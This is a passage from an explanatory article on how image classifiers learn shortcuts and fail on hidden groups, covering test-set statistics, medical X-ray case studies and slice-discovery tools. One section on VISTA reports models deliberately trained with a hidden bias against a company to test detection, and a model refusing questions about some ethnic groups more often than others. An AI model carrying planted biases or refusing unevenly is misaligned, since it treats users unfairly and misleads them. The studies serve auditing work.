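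Patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The model therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, and the overall figure did not show this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere, because serious forms of a disease are typically rarer than mild ones and so count for less in an average.

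A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures in the test set, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone, a rarer location. The test set had 38 subtle fractures, so the true detection rate for them could easily be five points higher or lower, although the difference from the overall rate was statistically significant.

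Not every such gap is dangerous. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, a model that separated normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of those cases had an abnormal label in the original data, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. Poor labels may therefore explain part of the gap, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the gap would harm patients.

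Researchers often compare a model's performance across properties that hospitals record, such as age and sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this comparison cannot reveal a failure linked to something the hospital did not record. Subtle differences in how a machine took the image are one example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that the failures that matter to doctors do not always match the information developers have.

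### Groups with too few test images

Even when engineers know which group to check, they may have too few images of it. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share *e* of a group's images, and the test set contains *n* of them, drawn independently. The probability that the test shows no error in the group is:

$$(1-e)^n$$

If the error rate for a group is 1% and the test set has 100 images of that group, the probability that the test shows no errors on them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one error requires 299 images. If the test set has no images of the group, the test can't reveal the problem, whatever the error rate.

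Detecting rarer errors takes far larger tests. In the earlier invented example, Google's app labelled 3 in every 10,000 photographs of Black people as apes. A test with 100 photographs of Black people would miss that error 97% of the time, and about 10,000 would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The former Google employees described the same problem when they complained that too few colleagues had tried the app before its release.

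The formula also shows how much a test without errors can establish. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible. For small error rates, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier makes no errors on *n* images, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Microsoft's service made no errors on the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men in *Gender Shades*, so its true error rate on such portraits was probably below 0.8%. None of the three services made an error on the lighter-skinned women from South Africa, but there were only about 27 of these women, so a true error rate as high as 11% would be consistent with that result.

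These calculations assume that the images are independent, but photographs of the same person or event are not. Google Photos mislabelled a whole series of Alciné's concert pictures, probably for the same reason each time. A test set of 100 photographs of ten people can therefore be closer to ten independent images than to 100.

A group that is rare in the training set is usually rare in the validation and test sets too, because engineers create all three by splitting one collection at random. If the collection has 100 photographs of a group and a tenth of the collection goes to the test set, about ten of those photographs will be available for testing. A classifier that mislabels 10% of the group would then have a 35% chance of making no errors on those ten.

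The number of groups also grows quickly when engineers combine several properties. Two sexes, ten skin tones, five age bands, three levels of light, and faces that are either fully visible or partly hidden make:

$$2 \times 10 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 600$$

Testing each of these 600 groups with 299 images would take 179,400 images. Even then, if the classifier had a 1% error rate in a group, the test would have only a 95% chance of showing at least one error there. Real collections have far too few people for this. When Buolamwini and Gebru's portraits are divided by country, sex and skin type, there is only one darker-skinned woman from Finland, and there are no darker-skinned people from Iceland.

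Test sets for skin tone still have such gaps. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports that FACET and Casual Conversations v2, two collections licensed for testing but not training, have limited coverage of several tones on the ten-tone Monk scale, including the five darkest. The paper's own collection of 42,313 images of 3,564 people covers the scale better but still has few images at either end. The paper also reports that darker tones are underrepresented in the CelebA portraits, which many studies of shortcuts use.

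Assigning people to groups is also difficult. In a check on 1,000 people from the new collection, annotators chose exactly the same skin tone only 38.8% of the time, although they were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Strong light can make a person with the darkest tone look like someone with the third-lightest. Results for narrow groups are therefore uncertain even with many images, and most uncertain for photographs with unusual lighting, where a classifier may also be most likely to fail.

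### When the cue also works in the test

Adding test images from the same source does not expose a shortcut, because the cue predicts the label in those images too. In the invented bird example from the previous section, the background predicted the correct label for 95% of the photographs and the shape for 92%. Each rule would score about the same on a test set drawn the same way, so engineers who pick the rule with the higher score will choose the background shortcut.

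*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem with chest X-rays from different hospitals. The study used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

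A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each original source separately, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Networks trained on just one of these sources scored about the same on that source, 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. Combining the training data therefore hardly changed how well a network could tell sick from healthy patients within one hospital, even though the AUC on the combined test X-rays was much higher.

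The pooled score can be higher than both separate scores because AUC compares pairs of patients, including pairs from different hospitals. At the recorded rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. So in about 73% of pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH. A rule that always ranks Mount Sinai higher gets all of those pairs right. In nearly all the other pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the rule does no better than chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that used only the hospital, and its AUC was 0.861.

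A network could easily follow such a rule. The team trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Technicians place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and the marker looked different at different hospitals. But the network could identify an NIH X-ray without the marker, because most regions of the image were each enough.

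To test whether differences in disease rates caused the inflated scores, the team made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
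| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on test X-rays from the same distribution as their training data. The network trained on equal pneumonia rates across hospitals had the worst score on that test, but it scored higher on the Indiana X-rays than all four networks trained on unequal rates. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise, but the contrast between the two tests is large.

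A high test score can hide an unintended rule even when all the images come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the differences between the images only after reviewing them manually.

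An individual person can also act as a cue. If a collection has several photographs of each person and engineers split it at random, the same people appear in both the training and test sets. A network can then score well on the test by recognizing a face or a room. Matias and colleagues think this explains why some earlier systems reported 99% accuracy at classifying skin tone, a task on which people often disagree. Their remedy is to put all of each person's pictures in the same set.

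### Tests at another hospital

Testing on data from a new source exposes many shortcuts that an ordinary test misses. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran such a test on a kind of model many groups built early in the pandemic. To replicate the usual training data, they took 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. For patients without the disease, they used the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. Since every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from the other, any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

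The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because those images all came from one region. These models also did well on their own test set and poorly on the other data.

Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not cause it. The team also considered whether the Spanish images were harder because some patients who test positive for the virus have normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when the team counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The best remaining explanation is that the models used shortcuts based on the source of the image. The team found that left–right markers and the position of the patient's shoulders both affected the models'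 output.

Testing a model at another hospital can still fail to reveal that it relies on a cue that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from either source. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, relying partly on sex will raise a model's score in the external test too. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

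Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung could score well at many hospitals. It would fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung have not yet had a drain inserted. Zech and colleagues warned of this possibility. An external test therefore has to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and testing at another hospital may not be enough.

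### High scores from a few pixels

Classifiers can also score highly on standard photograph collections when no object is recognisable in the pictures. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, studied this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Starting from a whole picture, they repeatedly blacked out the pixels whose removal least reduced a trained network's confidence in its label. They stopped when 5% of the pixels were left, or about 51 of the 1,024 in each picture.

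An 18-layer network that scored 95.2% on whole pictures scored 94.8% on these remnants, and its confidence was slightly higher on the remnants. Four people classifying similar remnants were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people looking at whole pictures.

The remaining pixels might have worked only because of a quirk in one trained network, as many adversarial images do, so Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the remaining pixels of the training pictures. These networks scored 95.0% on the remaining pixels of the test pictures. Networks trained on a random 5% of each picture's pixels scored only 51.3%. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of each picture's pixels scored 71.4%, compared with 77.5% for one that used whole pictures. Many of the important pixels in the ImageNet pictures were outside the main object, such as those showing the plate and table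 around a pizza or the bamboo near a panda.

Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. It differs from overfitting, in which a model learns details that apply only to its training images. Overfitting lowers the test score, so an ordinary test can detect it. The patterns behind overinterpretation also occur in the test images, so the score stays high.

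The high accuracy on remnants may partly reflect how the team made them. A network selected which pixels to keep based on the whole picture, so the selection itself could carry information about the label. Consistent with this, a second network trained in the same way on whole pictures classified the first network's remnants with only 25.8% accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a network can score well on a benchmark without a visible object, but weaker evidence about what networks use to classify whole pictures.

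### Errors that do more harm than others

Accuracy also treats every wrong label as equally bad. Suppose two classifiers each label 100,000 test images (the numbers are again invented). The first makes 3,000 errors, all of which confuse one dog breed with another. The second makes 2,990 errors, five of which label a person as an animal. The second has the higher accuracy, 97.01% against 97.00%, but few people would prefer it.

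Engineers can take this into account by giving each kind of error a cost, *c*, and calculating the mean cost over the test images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

If every error carries a penalty of 1, the mean penalty per image is the error rate. If labelling a person as an animal carries a penalty of 1,000 and every other error a penalty of 1, the second classifier's total rises to 7,985, while the first one's stays at 3,000. Choosing 1,000 is a moral judgement that can't be derived from test data.

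Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* why some wrong labels should be penalized much more heavily than others. A representational harm affects how people see a social group, and so the group's standing in society. The "gorillas" label harmed Black people in general as well as the two in the photographs, because it repeated an old racist comparison. Neither the label nor the pictures would have been offensive alone, so a check has to detect the combination.

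Someone therefore has to list the harmful combinations before testing, and Katzman and colleagues think a complete list is probably impossible. Comparing accuracy between groups does not solve this, because two groups can have equal error rates while only one receives insulting labels. Even correct labels can do harm. Some systems tend to label men by their profession and women by their appearance, and any of those labels that fit the picture would count as correct when accuracy is measured.

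Very rare errors matter more in a large service because it handles more photographs. Suppose a service labels a billion photographs of people a day and mislabels a person as an animal in one of every 10 million (also invented numbers), which makes 100 such errors a day. A test on 100,000 photographs of people would have a 99% chance of showing no such errors, and a test would need about 30 million photographs to have a 95% chance of showing at least one. A user is therefore likely to be the first to notice such an error, as Alciné was in 2015.

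## Finding the groups of images on which a classifier fails

To find a failing group before users do, engineers can collect images from a group they suspect and measure the classifier's error rate on them. If they don't suspect a particular group, they can use a program to search the classifier's mistakes for images that have something in common.

### Groups named in advance

Testing by named group begins with a list of attributes, such as age, skin tone and lighting, and the values each can take. Engineers label every test image for each attribute, count the images in each combination, and collect more where there are too few. They then report an error rate for each combination with a confidence interval. If a classifier mislabels a share *e* of *n* independent images, the 95% interval is roughly:

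$$e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

For a 15% error rate on 200 images (invented numbers), the interval runs from about 10% to 20%. The formula is unreliable for very small groups, which need an exact calculation. For example, one error in nine images is compatible with a true error rate from 0.3% to 48%.

*FACET* (2023) provides a public test set for this purpose, with 32,000 images showing 50,000 people. Its labels describe each person's perceived skin tone, gender presentation and age group, along with their hair type, lighting and role, such as hairdresser or farmer. The roles overlap with the classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, so engineers can check whether an ordinary classifier recognises farmers of every skin tone equally well.

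FACET's labels record how people look to an annotator, and annotators often disagree about skin tone. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) present FHIBE, a test set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people in the images reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, consented to this use and were paid.

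Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divides even this collection into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. Xiang and colleagues therefore looked for the best and worst results only among groups with at least ten people. The worst group also depended on the model, so results for one model are a poor guide to another's. Of two face detectors, RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with the second-lightest skin type, and MTCNN did worst on men of European ancestry with the fourth-lightest.

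Two test sets can also give opposite results for the same attribute. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on body pose and how much of the body was visible. Among images showing most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. A gap in accuracy between two groups can thus come from another attribute that is more common in one of them, and engineers can discover this only if somebody labelled that attribute too.

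A list of attributes includes only those its makers thought of. In the collapsed-lung data, for example, nobody had labelled chest drains until a radiologist noticed them in the misclassified images.

### Slice discovery with Domino

A "slice" is a group of images that share a property. Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices with high error when nobody has labelled the slices in advance. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used tool for this. It needs images with correct class labels and the classifier's prediction for each, but not the classifier's weights. The images must be ones the classifier did not train on. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified all its training images correctly, so a search of those would have found no errors.

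Domino first uses CLIP or a similar model to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Images that show similar things get similar embeddings.

It then sorts the images into *k* clusters with a mixture model, a statistical model in which each cluster has a centre, a spread and a share of the images. An ordinary mixture model would use only the embeddings. Domino's also uses the correct label and the predicted label, and it chooses the clusters that make this quantity as large as possible:

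$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

*P*(*S*ⱼ) is the share of images in cluster *j*. The other three factors are the probabilities that an image in that cluster has the embedding *z*ᵢ, the correct label *y*ᵢ and the predicted label *ŷ*ᵢ. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cluster and recalculating every cluster's centre, spread and label frequencies from those estimates.

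The exponent γ sets how much the labels count compared with the embedding. In an invented example, the classifier has called a waterbird on land a landbird, and the photograph could belong to either of two equally large clusters of waterbirds. Its embedding is three times as likely under the first cluster, but the classifier called only 5% of that cluster's birds landbirds, compared with 90% of the second's. If γ is 0, the labels don't count and the photograph has a 75% chance of belonging to the first cluster. If γ is 1, the comparison is 3 × 0.05 against 1 × 0.90, so the photograph has an 86% chance of belonging to the second. Misclassified images that look alike therefore end up in the same cluster.

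Engineers then rank the clusters by how far the predictions depart from the correct labels, and look at the worst first. To describe a cluster in words, Domino averages the embeddings of the cluster's images and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For waterbirds on land, this removes roughly what all waterbirds share and leaves what is unusual about these, such as the trees behind them. Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest.

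Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often Domino finds such groups in 1,235 tests, each with a group on which they knew the classifier did badly. The tests used photographs, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. Some groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a cue that usually accompanied the class, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph tests, the phrase it ranked highest as a description was the group's name or a synonym for 35% of the rare groups and 41% of the groups that lacked a cue.

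Domino thus missed nearly two-thirds of the failures that researchers had planted. For cues, its clustering step also did worse than the much simpler method of sorting images by correct label and predicted label, which puts all the waterbirds the classifier called landbirds in one group. This method probably works well because, when a classifier follows the background, most of the waterbirds it calls landbirds are pictured on land. Engineers who suspect a shortcut can therefore start by looking through the images in each group.

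With trained classifiers, CLIP's embeddings gave results nearly 15 percentage points better than the classifier's own internal features. The gap was much smaller for cues, which makes sense because a classifier that relies on a cue must represent it internally.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

A cluster of images is only useful if someone can tell what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained an 18-layer network to recognise objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and picked five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli. They made 60 sets of images that the network tended to get wrong. Domino produced 20 of the sets, a similar tool called PlaneSpot produced another 20, and the other 20 were random samples of the network's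 errors.

Each student saw 12 of these sets without knowing where they came from. For each set, the student looked at 20 images and described a group on which the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find up to 40 images that matched it, whether or not the network had classified them correctly. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

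| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its output were wrong.

The students could not have spotted the wrong descriptions by how well they fitted the images. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched a description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues explain that the tools search for images that the network misclassifies, so they can return the few failures from a group on which it usually succeeds. If a network misses 20 trains in snow and recognises 500 other trains in snow (invented numbers), a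 tool may show the 20. A person who saw only those 20 would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network cannot recognise trains in snow.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from the two tools. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions. The study had few participants, and none worked with the network professionally, so experts might do better. But its method of checking applies to any suspected group.

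### False discoveries

A search through enough groups will find some where accuracy is low just by chance. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes a tool that searches a very large number of groups. It uses a GPT model to choose attributes of the object, the background and the whole image, such as colour, clutter and sharpness, and to tag every image with a value for each. It then checks each combination of tags shared by at least ten images. For an 18-layer network that sorted pictures of five kinds of bear, the tool flagged 1,086 combinations of three tags on which accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below overall accuracy. One was white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which the network confused with polar bears.

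Some of these groups may look weak only by chance. Suppose a classifier is right 78% of the time on every kind of image, so it has no weak groups. In a group of ten images, it will get five or fewer right about 5% of the time, which puts its accuracy on that group more than 20 points below its overall accuracy. A search of 20,000 such groups would flag nearly 1,000 of them. For groups of 50 images, the chance falls to about 0.1%, so a higher minimum size removes most false discoveries, but it also excludes small groups on which the classifier really does fail.

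Another defence is a stricter statistical test. Xiang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among 100 groups takes 4,950 comparisons, so the threshold becomes about 0.00001. At that threshold, the test can detect few small groups, even when the classifier does much worse on them.

Testing each suspected group on new images avoids much of this loss. The images that led to the suspicion can't confirm it, because the search selected them for their errors. In the invented case, engineers could collect 100 new images for each of the 1,000 flagged groups and apply the same 20-point limit. Fewer than one of those groups would probably fail again by chance. This would take 100,000 more images, so engineers have to choose which groups to test.

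Chen and colleagues have some evidence that their tool finds real weaknesses. They took combinations of tags that it had flagged, replaced one tag with a similar one, and found that the network's accuracy on images with the new combinations was 7.6% lower than its overall accuracy. They also asked GPT to guess which combinations would be difficult, without telling it anything about the network, and accuracy on those was 18.4% lower. The tool's flagged groups did help to find harder images, but GPT found even harder ones using only its general knowledge about bears.

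### Searching for more failures

Engineers can also search for new images on which a classifier fails, rather than sorting a fixed set. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes AdaVision, a tool for doing this. The user describes a topic in words, such as "stop signs in snow", and the tool retrieves matching images on which to test the classifier. Once the classifier has failed on a few images, the tool uses those images and the topic to retrieve similar ones. GPT suggests further topics. Across 100 retrievals on each of 12 topics, this method found significantly more failures than a search that did not adapt to earlier results.

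The person in the loop also keeps the descriptions sensible. Automatic descriptions of clusters can be nonsense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", an example Chen and colleagues take from the AdaVision work. AdaVision starts with a description and then retrieves images that match it, so each group has a meaning from the start, and every new retrieval further tests whether the classifier really fails on that group.

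Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used an image generator instead of an image collection. They generated many pictures of a class, ran an ImageNet classifier on them and kept the ones it got wrong. A captioning model described these failures, and the generator made new pictures from the descriptions. If the classifier failed on the new pictures more often than on the class in general, the description probably named a real weakness.

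This procedure includes the confirmation step, since every suspected group gets a fresh set of images, which are easy to generate. The classifier might be failing because of some oddity in the generated images, so Wiles and colleagues also tested it with other generators and with real photographs from Google Image Search. They found that the failures carried over.

### Language models that propose and check groups

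More recent tools use a language model to propose the groups. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed et al., 2024) first finds the captions or medical report sentences that fit a classifier's correctly labelled images much better than its errors. For waterbirds, these included "a duck swimming in the ocean". GPT-4o uses the sentences to suggest what the classifier might depend on, in this case water. The tool then selects the images that lack the suggested property and checks whether the error rate on them is higher than for the whole class.

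On chest X-rays, the method identified the drains that indicate a collapsed lung. Its precision on medical images was about 50% higher than that of Domino and another clustering method. It can also use information not visible in the image, such as the settings a machine records with each X-ray. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) likewise uses reports and other records to audit medical classifiers. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the idea to programs that locate objects. A language model proposes failure patterns, and a second model checks them against specific regions of the image.

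Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let a language model run its own experiments in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, generates and edits images, observes how the tested model's score changes, and proposes an explanation. It then makes two new sets of images, one that should score high if the explanation is right and one that should score low. If the scores don't separate as expected, it revises the explanation and starts again.

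The team tested SAIA on 130 models, each built with a known dependence, such as a bird detector that responds less when there is no beach. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier tools that did not check their own conclusions. On widely used models, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

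SAIA did worse on models with two planted dependences. When a model needed both a wooden bench and a beach, SAIA identified both conditions in 80% of cases. When either one was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These figures come from five models of each kind. SAIA also did worse on dependences that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds mainly to men. The associations in the language model seem to limit which rules it tests, which makes unexpected rules harder to find. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may do better.

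These tools are hard to compare because most papers use different tests. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ran several of them on the same classifiers. The table shows what share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to the known failing group. MetaShift is a set of photographs with two classes, cats and dogs, in which cats are usually indoors and dogs outdoors.

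| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE (2026) | 83% | 84% | 91% |
| Domino (2022) | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| HiBug2 (2025) | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| GEORGE (2020) | 18% | 41% | 84% |
| Spotlight (2022) | 0% | 10% | 13% |

Domino did better than the newer HiBug2 on all three datasets. CB-SLICE did best, but it works only with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of named properties and then derives the class from those alone. When the class is wrong, engineers can see which property the network predicted incorrectly, and CB-SLICE groups the errors on this basis. In one group, the network classified landbirds as waterbirds mainly because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds.

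CB-SLICE requires somebody to label the properties first. For Waterbirds, these were 112 properties of the birds' bodies, plus the background. The list therefore already contained the cue that the method was supposed to discover, so CB-SLICE is closer to testing by named group than its high scores suggest.

Its explanations do have an advantage over those from a separate language or image model, because they come from the properties that the network itself used. When Konforti and colleagues used Domino to describe a group of misclassified women in CelebA, the description included "man", and another tool produced "native". Either word would have misled an engineer who acted on it.

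### Comparing a model with its peers

All these methods need somebody to know the right answer for each image. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, avoid this by comparing models with one another. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in free text. VISTA puts the same question about the same picture to several models, ten times each, and groups the answers by meaning. It then gives each model a suspicion score:

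$$\text{suspicion} = \text{confidence} \times \text{divergence}$$

Confidence is 1 if all ten of a model's answers mean the same thing, and lower if they vary. Divergence measures how much the model's mix of answers differs from the average mix of the other models, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The score is high only if a model's answers are consistent and differ from those of the other models.

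Liao and colleagues gave each of six models 1,900 combinations of picture and question, on 19 topics such as ethnic groups, brands and political ideas. They flagged the 142 responses that scored at least 0.6, or 1.2% of all responses. Four people reviewed these and confirmed 137. One model, LLaVA-NeXT, produced 84 of the flagged responses, and in some it inferred personal qualities from a Black person's face. Another, Phi-3.5-Vision, refused to answer 65% of questions about pictures of Asian people but 49% of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people. Four of the six models almost never refused.

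To see what the method misses, the team trained 15 models to be negative about a particular company. VISTA flagged 14 of them, along with two of 15 models that had received similar but harmless training. Nobody knows how many biases it misses when they arise without such tampering. It certainly misses any that the models share. For example, all six models were moderately negative about government surveillance, so none stood out.

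The same comparison could work for image classifiers. If five photo apps label a face "person" and a sixth labels it "animal", an engineer can tell which app to check without having labelled the picture. The comparison would miss failures that the classifiers share. Chen and colleagues compared the tenth of groups on which each model performed worst and found that, on average, 31% of these groups overlapped among three image classifiers and 86% among four object detectors. The comparison would therefore be more useful for classifiers than for detectors.

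### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for named groups | Group labels on every test image | Groups nobody thought of |
| Domino | Correct class labels and a good embedding | Groups that the embedding doesn't separate, or with too few images to form a cluster |
| HiBug2 | Correct class labels and reliable automatic tags | Properties not on the list of attributes |
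| CB-SLICE | Labels for many properties and a special type of network | Failures caused by unlabelled properties |
| AdaVision | A person's time and a large image collection | Topics that neither the person nor the model suggests |
| Wiles and colleagues' method, SAIA | An image generator that follows descriptions accurately | Failures on things the generator draws badly |
| VISTA | Several comparable models | Failures that all the models share |

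Methods that sort existing images also can't find a group that the images don't include, such as dark-skinned people in dim light, and they may miss a group that has only a handful of images. A test set of 1,000 images drawn like the Waterbirds training data would contain about 12 waterbirds on land, and the classifier would misclassify only some of them.

Image generators and web searches can supply images that the test set lacks, but they have gaps too. CLIP and image generators both do worse on things that rarely appear in captioned web pictures, so they are likely to be least reliable for the rare images on which a classifier most needs testing. For some groups, the only way to get test images is to ask people for new photographs, as Xiang and colleagues did at an average cost of $10.75 per image.

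## Finding out which rule causes the errors

Engineers who have found a group on which a classifier fails still don't know why it fails there. The photographs in a group usually have more in common than the property that defines it. For example, photographs of dark-skinned people may also differ from other photographs in hair, lighting, pose and background, and the classifier could be responding to any of these.

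Suppose a classifier ignores skin tone but does badly in poor light. It labels people as animals in 10% of dim photographs and 1% of bright ones (these numbers are invented). If 40% of the photographs of dark-skinned people are dim, but only 10% of those of light-skinned people, the error rates for the two groups are:

$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 1\% = 4.6\% \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 1.9\%$$

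An engineer who compared only the two groups would probably blame skin tone. Dark-skinned users get more errors whether the cause is skin tone or dim lighting, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adding dim photographs of people of any skin tone would help this classifier, but adding bright photographs of dark-skinned people would do little.

### Rival explanations for one label

Rules other than the obvious guess, "dark face means animal," could have produced the 2015 Google Photos error. Engineers can tell these rules apart by changing one property of a photograph at a time.

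| Possible reason for the "animal" label | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The skin is dark | Skin tone, with the contrast within the face held fixed | Darker versions get the label more often |
| The face has little contrast | Contrast, with average brightness held fixed | Low-contrast faces get the label whatever their skin tone |
| The picture is dim | The light in the whole scene | Light-skinned people also get the label in dim pictures |
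| Something hides part of the face | The pose, or an object in front of the face | Hidden faces get the label whatever their skin tone |
| The hair or face shape is rare in the training data | Hair or face shape, with skin tone held fixed | The label follows the hair or the shape |
| The background resembles those of animal pictures | The background behind the same person | The label follows the background |
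| The label list has no better match | The list, with the picture left alone | The label disappears when a suitable one is available |

The classifier might also fail only when two of these conditions occur together. If it fails only on faces that are both dark and partly hidden, neither darkening a fully visible face nor covering part of a pale one will cause an error. Engineers therefore need to test combinations of changes as well as single changes. Testing every combination of four properties with two settings each requires 16 versions of every photograph.

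People often skip finding out which rule causes the errors when one sounds plausible. In a well-known story, the US Army trained a neural network to detect tanks in photographs. It seemed to work perfectly until somebody noticed that all the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned the weather. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s. The accounts differ on what the network learned. In one, it used the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the tank pictures in the morning and the rest after lunch. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said the difference was in how a laboratory had developed two rolls of film.

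Branwen and others searched for years without finding a primary source for the story, and Branwen concludes that the events probably never happened. The story may have come from a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. People believed it partly because a network could certainly learn to use brightness, but nobody who repeated the story could cite a test showing that this network did.

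### Attribution heatmaps

An attribution heatmap uses colour to show how much each pixel of an image contributed to a label. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the label's score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

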